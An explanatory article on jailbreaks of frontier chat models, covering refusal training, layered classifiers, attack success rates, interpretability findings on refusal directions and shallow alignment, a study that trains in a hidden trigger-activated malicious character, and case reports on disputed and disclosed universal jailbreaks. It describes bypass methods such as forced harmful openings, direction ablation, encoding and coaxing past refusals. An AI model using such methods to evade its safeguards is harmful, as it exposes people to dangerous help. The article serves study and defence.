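# Jailbreaks of frontier chat models: what published examples show about refusal training, and how they are reported

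## What refusal training is and what a jailbreak is

Frontier chat models are the most capable general-purpose language models that companies offer to the public, as chatbots or through a programming interface for other software. A model that can help a virologist plan an experiment, or a security engineer find a flaw in a browser, could give the same help to someone who means to cause harm. Developers therefore train their models to decline certain requests, which is called refusal training. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get it to produce what its safeguards are meant to block.

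Much of the recent evidence comes from models made by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Both companies expect jailbreaks to persist. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the company's safety tests of that model, describes jailbreaks as "an endemic issue for AI models". Anthropic wrote in its announcement *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is probably impossible to make any model fully proof against jailbreaks. Neither company relies on refusal training alone, which makes a published jailbreak harder to interpret than it looks.

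### How a model learns to refuse

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word across a very large amount of text. At that point it has no consistent tendency to refuse. Given the start of dangerous instructions, it tends to continue them, because such text usually continues that way. Developers train the model to refuse later, in post-training, by combining several methods.

The simplest way to train a model to refuse is to show it examples. People or other models write requests paired with good replies, and further training adjusts the model's weights to make such replies more likely. Some examples pair a dangerous request with a refusal. Others must pair a harmless request that sounds alarming, such as a question about killing a frozen computer process, with a full answer. Without these, the model learns to react to alarming words and turns ordinary users away, which developers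 call over-refusal. For Astra's biology training, OpenAI took examples from real use and synthetic conversations, and built some of them around scenarios of how an attacker might work.

Nobody can write an example for every request, so developers also use reinforcement learning, which trains the model on answers it produces itself. In the version that relies on human judgements, the model writes two or more answers to one request and a person picks the best. The developer then trains a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each answer a score *r*. Under the usual formula, the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so it is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when A leads by two points. The chat model then answers many requests, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty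 for moving too far from the model's starting point. If the judges preferred refusals to dangerous requests and full answers to harmless ones, the chat model learns to respond in the same way.

An AI can also do the judging. In constitutional AI, one such method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares answers against a list of written principles. This costs far less than paying people to read dangerous text, but the model being trained can inherit the judging model's blind spots. With either kind of judge, training produces a learned tendency to refuse, not a fixed rule, and that tendency can weaken on requests unlike the training material.

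Refusal training can be more explicit for models that write a chain of thought, in which they plan their reply before answering. In deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI published in 2024, researchers gave a model the written safety policy along with a request and had it reason about which parts applied. A judging model filtered out the poor attempts. The researchers then trained the chat model on the rest with the policy text removed, so that it had to learn the rules rather than look them up. They followed this with reinforcement learning, using a judge that could see the policy. OpenAI credits this kind of reasoning with making models better at resisting attempts to get around safety rules.

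A flat refusal depends on a yes-or-no decision about the request. Many questions in biology and computer security are hard to decide this way, because a student, a defender and an attacker may all ask the same thing. OpenAI has therefore moved to what it calls safe completions, where the reply is judged instead of the request. Training penalises a reply that violates the policy and otherwise rewards helpfulness. The model can then explain in general terms how a pathogen spreads and leave out the laboratory detail.

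Partial answers can also be risky. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, asked an early variant of OpenAI's newest model for help evading the screening of DNA orders (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). In some cases the model swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio warned that such help could still apply to a dangerous sequence.

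Developers also train chat models to withstand jailbreak attempts generated by attacker models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra on the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship it had released two months earlier. The comparison calls for some caution because OpenAI had aimed the prompts in the system card's fixed jailbreak tests at earlier models, which lowers those models' scores. However, half of the prompts came from an attacker model that had supplied none of Astra's training data, so the gain probably reflects more than memorised attacks.

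A model's refusal rate on harmful requests means little without its refusal rate on harmless ones. On biology tests of the model alone, safe replies to the most severe requests rose from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, while the share of harmless requests not wrongly refused fell from 98.9% to 97.8%. Gains also don't always carry over to the next model. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card for OpenAI's November models, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that OpenAI adjusted both models' refusal boundaries after it saw their resistance to jailbreaks regress.

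### One request and the points where it can stop

If someone asks GPT-6 Astra for laboratory help with a dangerous virus, the response can depend on the account as well as the request. OpenAI trained a stricter refusal boundary into the model as a setting, which the company can switch on for accounts it has assessed as higher risk. Vetted life-science organisations can obtain a looser configuration for specified work.

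The conversation also passes through safety classifiers, which are automated systems separate from the chat model. They check requests, answers or the model's internal signals and block what they classify as dangerous. In OpenAI's design, a fast classifier checks only whether the material concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, the classifier passes the conversation to a slower, specially trained model called the safety reasoner.

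The chat model may then refuse or give a safe partial answer. This is the only step in the sequence where refusal training applies. If the model instead begins a harmful answer, activation classifiers may detect it. They monitor activations, the numbers the network computes as it writes, for patterns that tend to precede harmful content. When such a pattern appears, the system pauses the text before it reaches the user while a separate check determines whether to block it. The safety reasoner also compares the generated response with a catalogue of threats and blocks any match it rates as high risk.

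Even if an answer gets past all of these safeguards, OpenAI can still act against the account. Accounts that cross set thresholds go to deeper automated review and sometimes to human reviewers, and OpenAI can restrict, suspend or ban them. This can't take back an answer already given, but it can still hinder an attacker who needs more help. In biology, OpenAI expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so a ban partway through would be a considerable setback.

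Anthropic arranges its layers somewhat differently. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a single chatbot may return text from two models. The system prompt, the standing instructions a company places before each conversation, can also act as a safeguard. Anthropic dealt with weaknesses in how the new models discussed suicide and self-harm largely by changing the system prompt of its own chat site.

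Several layers of protection work better than one only to the extent that they fail on different requests. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason. But separate checks can still miss many of the same requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that, on a deliberately hard set of cybersecurity cases, the monitoring system caught 74.9% when it examined prompts, 79.8% when it examined generated text, and 80.6% overall. If the two checks had missed cases independently, only about 5% would have escaped both. Assuming that the overall figure counts a catch by either check, about 19% did. The two checks therefore missed mostly the same cases, which is unsurprising because they are parts of one monitoring system. Multiplying the miss rates of such layers together would understate how many requests get past all of them.

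### Jailbreaks, narrow and universal

OpenAI and Anthropic use the word "jailbreak" slightly differently. In its robustness tests, OpenAI defines jailbreaks as prompts that aim to circumvent refusal training, and it runs those tests on the model without its production filters. Anthropic uses the word for any technique that bypasses a model's safeguards, including classifiers. Anthropic's broader definition is more useful for published examples because members of the public always interact with the whole system. However, under that definition, calling something a jailbreak doesn't specify which safeguards the attacker bypassed.

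A narrow jailbreak unlocks one or a few specific behaviours. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most harmful requests in one or several domains without being redesigned for each request, though the exact threshold varies between studies. Developers worry far more about universal jailbreaks. For cybersecurity, OpenAI's reason is that serious misuse takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. An attacker who needs a new technique for each exchange faces steeply rising effort and gets worse results from the model, while a universal technique removes that extra effort.

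The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate:

attack success rate = harmful answers obtained ÷ harmful requests made

If a technique draws harmful answers to 12 of 100 dangerous requests, its attack success rate is 12%. Some testers count every attempt in the denominator, while others count each request once and call it a success if any of several attempts worked. A technique with an independent 5% chance per attempt succeeds at least once in 20 attempts about 64% of the time. The numerator depends on what testers count as a harmful answer. Astra's 91.5% refusal rate implies an attack success rate of at most 8.5% on the same tests. The rate may be lower because a reply that is not a refusal may still contain nothing useful.

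### Two neighbouring attacks

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, though reports often classify it as a type of jailbreak. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and asks for something the model should refuse no matter who asks. In an indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material the model will read while working for someone else, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. The user is typically the victim, and the resulting action, such as forwarding a file, may be one the model would rightly perform if the user had asked for it.

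Direct prompt injection is closer to jailbreaking. The user tries to override higher-priority instructions from the developer or from a business that has built a product on the model. The goal can be harmless, such as getting a discount that a shop's chatbot has no authority to give. On OpenAI's automated tests, Astra withstood 99.99% of direct injections and 99.79% of indirect ones, compared with 91.5% of cybersecurity jailbreaks. The test sets differ too much for an exact comparison, but a high score against injection cannot substitute for one against jailbreaks.

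System prompt extraction means getting a model to reveal the hidden instructions that precede a conversation. It breaks confidentiality and may help someone plan a later attack. The revealed text is rarely dangerous in itself, and a model that reveals it may still refuse every request about weapons.

### Which layer failed?

When a harmful answer gets out, we need to know which layer failed before we can treat the example as evidence about refusal training, because either layer can fail while the other works.

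SecureBio found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests about evading DNA screening when its biological classifiers were off. Earlier pre-release models had refused all of them in the same condition. Every version with production safeguards blocked all the requests, so an outsider testing the finished product could not have seen that the model itself had almost stopped refusing. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request with the classifiers off. The gap would have mattered to anyone who found a way past the classifiers, and to trusted users for whom OpenAI switches them off.

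In the reverse case, a filter misses a dangerous request but the model declines it, so the user sees an ordinary refusal. GPT-5.6's monitoring missed roughly one in five hard cybersecurity cases, and those would end this way whenever the model itself refused. Good refusal training can therefore hide weak filters, just as filters hid a weak model in SecureBio's test.

OpenAI's monitors block some assistance that has both peaceful and harmful uses and that its models aren't trained to refuse. A jailbreak that extracts this material bypasses the monitors rather than the model's refusal training. A reported bypass of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 seems to be a similar case. It led the model to identify software vulnerabilities, which Anthropic regards as routine defensive work that its classifiers block out of caution, and the company responded to the bypass with a new classifier. Anthropic provides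 the same underlying model, as Mythos 5, to trusted partners for defensive work.

The cleanest way to tell whether a failure lies in the filters or in refusal training is to run the same attack with the filters on and off. OpenAI did this with the best universal jailbreak that its automated search had found against GPT-5.6 Sol. Under attack, the model completed 83.0% of cybersecurity benchmark tasks with the filters off, 10.0% with them on, and 0% after further repairs, so the filters clearly prevented most of the completions. The experiment shows much less about refusal training, because the model completed 83.6% of the same tasks with no jailbreak, which suggests that its trained refusals weren't preventing it from completing them even without the attack.

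Few people outside the companies can make that comparison. On the public product, a blocked attack shows only that at least one layer worked. A successful attack shows more, because every layer that should have stopped the answer failed, including refusal training if the model's training covered that kind of request. Outsiders need the developer's policies to know what the training covered. They can identify the layer that stopped a failed attack only with the sort of access that OpenAI gave its hired testers for Astra, who received feedback on blocking decisions at different stages of the system.

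## Why trained refusals leave gaps: theory and studies of model internals

People outside the companies can rarely switch off a commercial model's filters, so they study refusal training in other ways. Some infer likely weaknesses from how developers train models, then test those inferences on the public products. Others work with open models, whose weights anyone can download, and record or alter the activations while the model answers. This work has produced several explanations of why refusals fail. Some are compatible with each other, and some have held up better than others.

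### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed competing objectives as one of two reasons refusals fail. Pretraining rewards likely continuations, instruction training rewards doing what the user asks, and refusal training rewards refusing harmful requests. A jailbreak can set up a prompt so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or writing a very unlikely continuation, and the model answers instead. Reinforcement learning builds in this conflict by penalizing the model for moving far from its starting point.

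The other reason is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers a much wider range of text than refusal training does, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form without having been trained to refuse requests in that form.

To test competing objectives, the researchers used 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, answered 3% of them with no attack. A prompt that set instruction-following against refusal raised this to 25%, while a control with the instructions reversed lowered it to 0%. A second prompt that created such a conflict got answers to 22%, compared with 6% for its control. On Anthropic's Claude v1.3, the first prompt worked on 16% of requests and the second on none. The samples are small (22% is seven requests), but the comparison with the controls shows that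 the conflict itself mattered, not just the extra text.

A comparison between a stronger and a weaker model gave evidence of mismatched generalisation. When the researchers disguised harmful requests with a text encoding, GPT-4 answered 34% of them. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, and 91% of its replies were unclear, apparently because it could not follow the encoded text. GPT-4's greater ability had made it vulnerable to an attack that rarely worked on the weaker model. Claude v1.3's refusals were also uneven. It resisted every role-play attack, and even refused a harmless request in that format, but at least one of the 28 attacks tested succeeded for each of the 32 harmful requests.

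Later work supports the same conclusion. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) found that several leading models often stopped refusing a request after ordinary rewording. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further evidence from attacks that move a request outside the range of the safety training.

Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models alone would not solve either problem. Scaling does not remove the conflict in the training objective, and it adds abilities that refusal training must then cover. They also argued that a safeguard has to be about as capable as the model it protects, since a filter cannot block an encoded request that it cannot decode.

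Both explanations are testable. Evidence that attacks worked equally well after the conflict was removed would count against competing objectives. Mismatched generalisation would be less plausible if models failed as often on kinds of request that their training covered thoroughly as on kinds it left out. But outsiders seldom know what the training covered, so they can assign almost any successful jailbreak to one explanation or the other after the fact. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly on closed models. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the pair a prominent hypothesis and described the specific reasons for failure as insufficiently understood.

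### A theorem about rare behaviour

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, a prompt does not have to be extremely long or strange to bring back a harmful answer, even if training has made that answer extremely rare.

They begin by giving every sentence a behaviour score *B* between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good). They then write the model's probability distribution over text, before any prompt, as a mixture:

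P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad one. The theorem needs three assumptions:

- α is greater than zero, however small.
- P₋ has an average score of at most γ, a negative number, whatever the prompt.
- Text drawn from P₋ stays distinguishable from text drawn from P₊. Each further sentence adds, on average, more than a fixed amount β to the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that P₋ and P₊ give it.

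Then for any ε > 0 there is a prompt that pushes the model's average score below γ + ε, and it needs no more than about this many sentences:

n = (1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The idea behind the proof is Bayes' rule. Once the model has read a prompt *s*, the odds that it continues like P₋ rather than P₊ are

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

If the prompt consists of text typical of P₋, the second ratio grows by a factor of roughly e^β with every sentence. The odds become even after about log(1/α)/β sentences, and soon afterwards the model behaves almost as if it were P₋ alone. If α is one in a million and β is 5, the odds become even after about 2.8 sentences. Making the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only 1.4 sentences. Sampling many replies and keeping the best-behaved one also increases the required prompt length only logarithmically.

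Wolf and colleagues tested this theory on Llama 2 13B, an open chat model from Meta. For agreeableness, they estimated the crossover at about three sentences, close to the length at which the model's behaviour actually changed. However, nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, so they approximated it with a copy retrained to behave badly. The result also may not extend to outputs such as a working laboratory protocol, which is very different from a disagreeable sentence.

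The theorem shows that a short prompt exists, but not how hard it is to find. The proof draws the prompt from P₋, which an attacker doesn't have. However, the formula gives an upper bound, so easier prompts may also exist. The score covers only the next sentence, while serious misuse needs long and accurate answers. The proof also leaves out classifiers and account bans.

The bound's assumptions are also open to question. Anyone can write a distribution as a mixture, but only experiments can show whether a real model contains a component that stays bad under every prompt and stays distinguishable. If the shortest successful prompts turned out longer than the bound, at least one assumption would be wrong for that model. In one measurement, β was about five times larger in the chat model than in the pretrained model. This suggests that training with human feedback may make bad behaviour rarer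 but also easier to single out, which Wolf and colleagues left as a conjecture.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) works out the most reward that a training method can gain for a given distance from the base model. This result clarifies the trade-off behind competing objectives, but it does not bound what an attacker can obtain.

### Refusals that rest on the first few words

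A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of a complete harmful answer is therefore a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(the rest, given that opening)

The chance of a full harmful answer is the chance that the model starts one multiplied by the chance that it then continues. Training can reduce the overall chance by reducing only the first of these. If the chance of a harmful opening falls from 50% to 0.1% while the chance of continuing stays at 90%, the full answer becomes 500 times rarer. But if anything gets the model past the opening, it still has a 90% chance of completing the answer.

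In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the chat versions of two open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with the versions that had only been through pretraining. On harmful answers, the predictions of each model's two versions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less afterwards.

A second experiment showed that those tokens strongly affect whether a reply is harmful. The pretrained Llama model, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions. When the researchers started its reply with a stock refusal phrase, the rate dropped to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. When they started the chat model's reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time. The rate rose to 57.0% with forty tokens.

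Ordinary training gives a model little incentive to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example replies don't write a refusal halfway through a dangerous answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalised for what would follow one.

If this account is right, deeper training should weaken several kinds of attack at once. Qi and colleagues retrained the Llama chat model on examples that return to a refusal after a harmful start, and the 42.1% success rate fell to 2.8%. On the same instructions, the success rate of computer-optimised attack strings fell only by about half, from 36.5% to 18.4%. Shallow training therefore explains a good part of that model's weakness, but not all of it.

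More recent work suggests that the shallowness comes from how models are trained and is not a fixed property of language models. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared training in stages with a standard method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe answers, its measure of how strongly training suppressed each token rose from 3.3 to 9.0, averaged over three models. The models trained in stages also resisted forced openings better.

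Models seem to retain information about harm once an answer is under way. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn into the answer and read the activations there. These activations separated harmful from harmless text more clearly as the answer grew longer. The separation was much weaker at the ordinary tokens of the answer. The information was therefore in the network but had little effect on the next word.

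### One direction or several

The activations at any point in a network are a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as coordinates. A direction is a fixed pattern of change across those numbers. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction that controls refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). They subtracted the average activations on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones.

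Removing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, including a question about the physical benefits of yoga. Refusal was a small addition to these models' underlying abilities, which hardly changed when the direction was removed. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on a broad knowledge test after the removal and 79.9% before.

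The same study also hints that the direction was not the whole refusal mechanism, since a system prompt could apparently still hold back harmful answers in the Llama-2 family after the direction was removed. Without the direction, Llama-2 70B gave harmful answers to 62.9% of test requests when it had no system prompt and to 4.4% when it had its default one. Qwen 72B, a Chinese open model, showed no such difference.

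Altering activations requires access to the model's weights, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have. To connect the finding with ordinary jailbreaks, Arditi and colleagues examined one attack string on a 1.8-billion-parameter model. Adding the string to harmful requests lowered the refusal signal to the level seen with harmless ones, while random strings of the same length left it high. The parts of the network that contributed most to the signal had shifted their attention from the request to the added string. The researchers cautioned that one string and one small model are not enough to support a general explanation.

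Work since 2025 has revised the claim that a single direction controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) replaced the subtraction of averages with a systematic search. They looked for directions that make refusal steadily more likely when added, and that stop refusals when removed without changing answers to harmless requests. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of such directions, in which any positive combination of a few basic directions also controls refusal. They also found directions that work independently, so that removing one leaves the effect of another intact, which rules out a literal reading of the 2024 result.

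In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) offer a plausible explanation of why one direction worked so well. They sorted refusals and similar responses into 11 groups, including safety refusals, responses to requests beyond the model's abilities and responses to questions too vague to answer. In Gemma-2-9B, each group had its own direction, and some pairs of directions were almost at right angles. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect across the models tested, making them refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused, for instance by citing a policy or asking for missing details.

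Removing the safety direction had a more selective effect. Safety refusals collapsed, but refusal rates were still about 30% to 50% in the groups unrelated to safety. Joad and colleagues attribute this pattern to a core of internal features shared by all kinds of refusal, plus more specialised features for particular topics and styles.

The simple version is still useful for measurement. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (November 2026) extracts a refusal direction from the newer Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B using essentially the 2024 method, and checks that adding and removing the direction has the intended effects.

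### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

A refusal direction might represent either the decision to refuse or the danger of the request, and the distinction affects how developers should fix a jailbreak. If the jailbreak keeps the model from detecting the danger, they need to improve how the model represents danger. If the model detects the danger and answers anyway, they need to strengthen the link between detecting danger and refusing.

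Early evidence favoured the view that jailbreaks work by hiding a request's harmfulness from the model. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) measured activation along a harmfulness direction in several open models and found that successful jailbreaks lowered it significantly in most of them. The effect was strongest in Vicuna 13B and much weaker in MPT 7B.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether they will refuse it. In Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models, activations at the last token of the user's request grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model answered it. Activations at the last token of the whole prompt, just before the reply, grouped by whether the model was about to refuse.

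Zhao and colleagues tested whether the harmfulness signal concerned harm by giving the model harmless requests and then asking whether each request could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The refusal signal fell under some jailbreaks while the harmfulness signal stayed high.

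A reader of the forum version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* pointed out that "refusal" in this test just means answering "No", which isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the direction may produce the wording of refusal rather than a deeper decision to decline. This narrows their claim about refusal but does little to weaken the evidence for a separate harmfulness signal.

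*HARC* (2026) suggests how both accounts could be right. It compared jailbreaks that suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact, jailbreaks that suppressed the harmfulness signal while the refusal signal stayed active, and jailbreaks that suppressed both. With the first two kinds, both signals came back strongly once the model had begun its answer, too late to change course. That fits the finding that refusals depend on the opening words. The results also count against any theory that all jailbreaks work through one internal change.

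### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, ask why a particular jailbreak worked instead of looking for a general mechanism. Their method, LOCA, starts from a request the model refuses and a jailbroken version it answers. It breaks the model's activations for both into features that people can interpret. It then estimates which single feature would do most to move the predicted first word back towards a refusal if copied from the refused version into the jailbroken one. LOCA copies that feature, recalculates and repeats.

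On a Llama chat model, six changes on average were enough to restore the refusal, while earlier methods often failed even with 20. The researchers also applied the method to Gemma and Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters. In early layers, the changes that mattered most were at the words of the request. In later layers, they were almost all at punctuation and the formatting markers that follow the request.

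This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers altered the supposed cause and the refusal returned. But it shows only that the changes were sufficient to restore the refusal. Another small set of changes might have worked as well, and the changes that restored the refusal may not have reversed what the jailbreak did. Because LOCA ranks changes by the first word of the reply, it also relies on the shallowness that Qi and colleagues criticised. A model whose refusals did not depend on the opening of the reply would need a different measure.

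In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose that training gives a model a character, a hidden and stable disposition that shapes its answers across subjects, and that some prompts bring out a bad character. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on answers about health, careers and car maintenance written in a malicious character. These models became far more misaligned than models trained on plain bad advice, while their scores on a broad knowledge test barely changed.

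In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on 500 examples that paired a cue with bad behaviour and 500 normal examples without the cue. The bad character then appeared when the cue was present and stayed near its ordinary level otherwise. Such a model could pass a standard safety test that lacks the cue and still fail later when the cue appears.

The account predicts that prompts matching a bad character should work better on models that have acquired it, and Su and colleagues report that such prompts did make their models substantially easier to jailbreak. If the prompts worked equally well on the original models, the character would not explain why they work. Such a character is a more concrete version of the badly behaved component in Wolf and colleagues' theorem. But Su and colleagues trained the character into their models, so their experiments show that a hidden disposition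 can produce jailbreaks, not that one causes them in models that nobody trained to be malicious.

### From open models to commercial ones

Every study of internals described here used open models, most with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues warned that their result might not hold for larger models or the proprietary models of the time. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, adds that researchers first demonstrated this result only in English.

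Mismatched generalisation has the strongest case for applying to current frontier models, because the original evidence for it came from commercial models and similar gaps still appear. SecureBio found one in an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra without needing a clever attack. However, GPT-6 Astra improved on partly unfamiliar jailbreak prompts, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the theory, in which refusals never extend beyond the attacks used in training.

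The finding that safety training is shallow is less certain to apply to current commercial models. These models often reason before they answer, so the first words a user sees are no longer the first words the model writes. Their safe completions may also contain no stock refusal phrase. The Llama-2 and Gemma results don't show how often current models would recover from a harmful start. A developer could measure this by starting a model's reasoning or its answer in a harmful direction.

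OpenAI's activation classifiers suggest that patterns linked to harmful content are readable inside a commercial model too. They don't show whether its refusals depend on one direction, a cone of directions or something else. Someone who sees only the chat window knows even less. The three kinds of jailbreak in *HARC* changed the models' internal signals in three different ways, but in each case the user would have seen only a harmful answer instead of a refusal.

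## Single published examples and what they prove

Most of what the public learns about jailbreaks comes from screenshots and forum posts by people who saw only the chat window. These resemble case reports in medicine, in which a doctor describes what happened to one patient. A case report can reveal a previously unknown side effect, but it can't show how common the side effect is. A company's blog post about an attack on its own model is also a case report, though the company has different interests and much better access to the records. Two recent cases differ widely in how much they establish.

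### The claim against Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Within days Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker known for jailbreaking AI models, claimed on X to have "liberated" it. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny claimed to have obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives, and posted several screenshots as evidence. Pliny also released what was supposedly the model's system prompt.

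Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the posts did not demonstrate a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. It said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. A wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had got around the safeguards to produce dangerous content. Anthropic described the technique as coaxing the model to continue after it had declined, which it called a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models. It added that overcoming the model's refusals would not switch off its classifiers.

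Anthropic denied that Pliny had beaten the filters, but it did not deny that a persistent user could talk the model out of a refusal, which is the most informative part of the reply for anyone interested in refusal training. It also used "jailbreak" more narrowly than it usually does, saying that a true jailbreak had to bypass core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. By 30 June, Anthropic was describing all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far as minor, meaning that they did not reach the core harmful behaviours its classifiers are meant to block. If that included Pliny's, Anthropic was now counting as a jailbreak something it had earlier said was not one.

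Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, so it is hard to tell which model wrote the answers. Anthropic said at launch that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no such switch. That average is a poor guide to Pliny's topics, because Anthropic had set Fable to hand over most requests about biology and chemistry. A chemistry answer in a Fable window could easily have come from Opus. A complete transcript should include the notice of a switch, but a cropped screenshot might not. The new classifiers announced at launch did not cover psychological manipulation, so an answer on that subject would be better evidence about Fable's own refusals.

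The alleged system prompt is not evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic publishes its system prompts, and its later proposal for grading jailbreaks excludes techniques that reveal them.

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's findings because only the company can search its logs. It keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, so it could look for the conversations behind the screenshots, but its review of recent use would miss any bypass that its detection methods failed to recognise. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, point out that developers have a reason to understate how severe jailbreaks are, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing.

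Independent testers had little time to try Pliny's technique. On 12 June Anthropic suspended Fable 5 because of US export controls, which followed a separate report by Amazon researchers. When the model returned on 1 July, it had a new cybersecurity classifier, so anyone who tested the technique then was testing a somewhat different system.

Meanwhile, the claim was spreading as fact. Europa Press, a Spanish news agency, announced in the headline of *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026) that someone had broken the model's security in under 48 hours and extracted cyberattack manuals and chemical processes. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a post on security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, said that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". It also described Fable 5 as the safe version of Mythos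 Preview, an earlier model, when its actual counterpart is Mythos 5.

### A jailbreak that came out of safety research

In August 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper was working at MATS, an AI safety research and training programme, on monitors to detect AI agents misbehaving covertly. He had planned to publish the project's code, but on 9 September he began to wonder whether someone could misuse one of the tools in it. Two or three hours later he had turned the tool into a universal jailbreak that worked reliably on one model. Within about three days he had confirmed that it worked on three of the four frontier models he tried, without adjusting it for each one.

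He later tested 23 models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers, but none from OpenAI. The test consisted of 179 requests for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. An automated judge scored the answers, and only a perfect score counted as a success. The attack succeeded 84% to 100% of the time on the nine most vulnerable models, which included models from DeepSeek, Google and Meta and an older Claude. Every model gave at least one fully harmful answer except Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and the three newer Claude models in the test.

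Barton-Cooper discovered afterwards that other researchers had already documented every technique in the jailbreak, so he had exposed a weakness to a combination of known techniques. Mismatched generalisation would explain that weakness if developers had trained their models against each technique separately, but outsiders don't know whether they had.

When he published his results in 2026, he withheld the prompt and any explanation of how its parts fit together. He reported his tests of which parts mattered most, but numbered the parts instead of naming them. AI safety institutes and affected developers can ask him for the full version.

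Barton-Cooper started reporting the jailbreak in September 2025 and tried to reach every affected developer, using informal channels when he couldn't find official ones. Some developers fixed the weakness, while others released new models without addressing it. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has a bug bounty that pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses, but the company excludes problems with model behaviour and directs reports of those to a safety email address. Barton-Cooper wrote to that address in October 2025. He and Gleave say he attached screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response.

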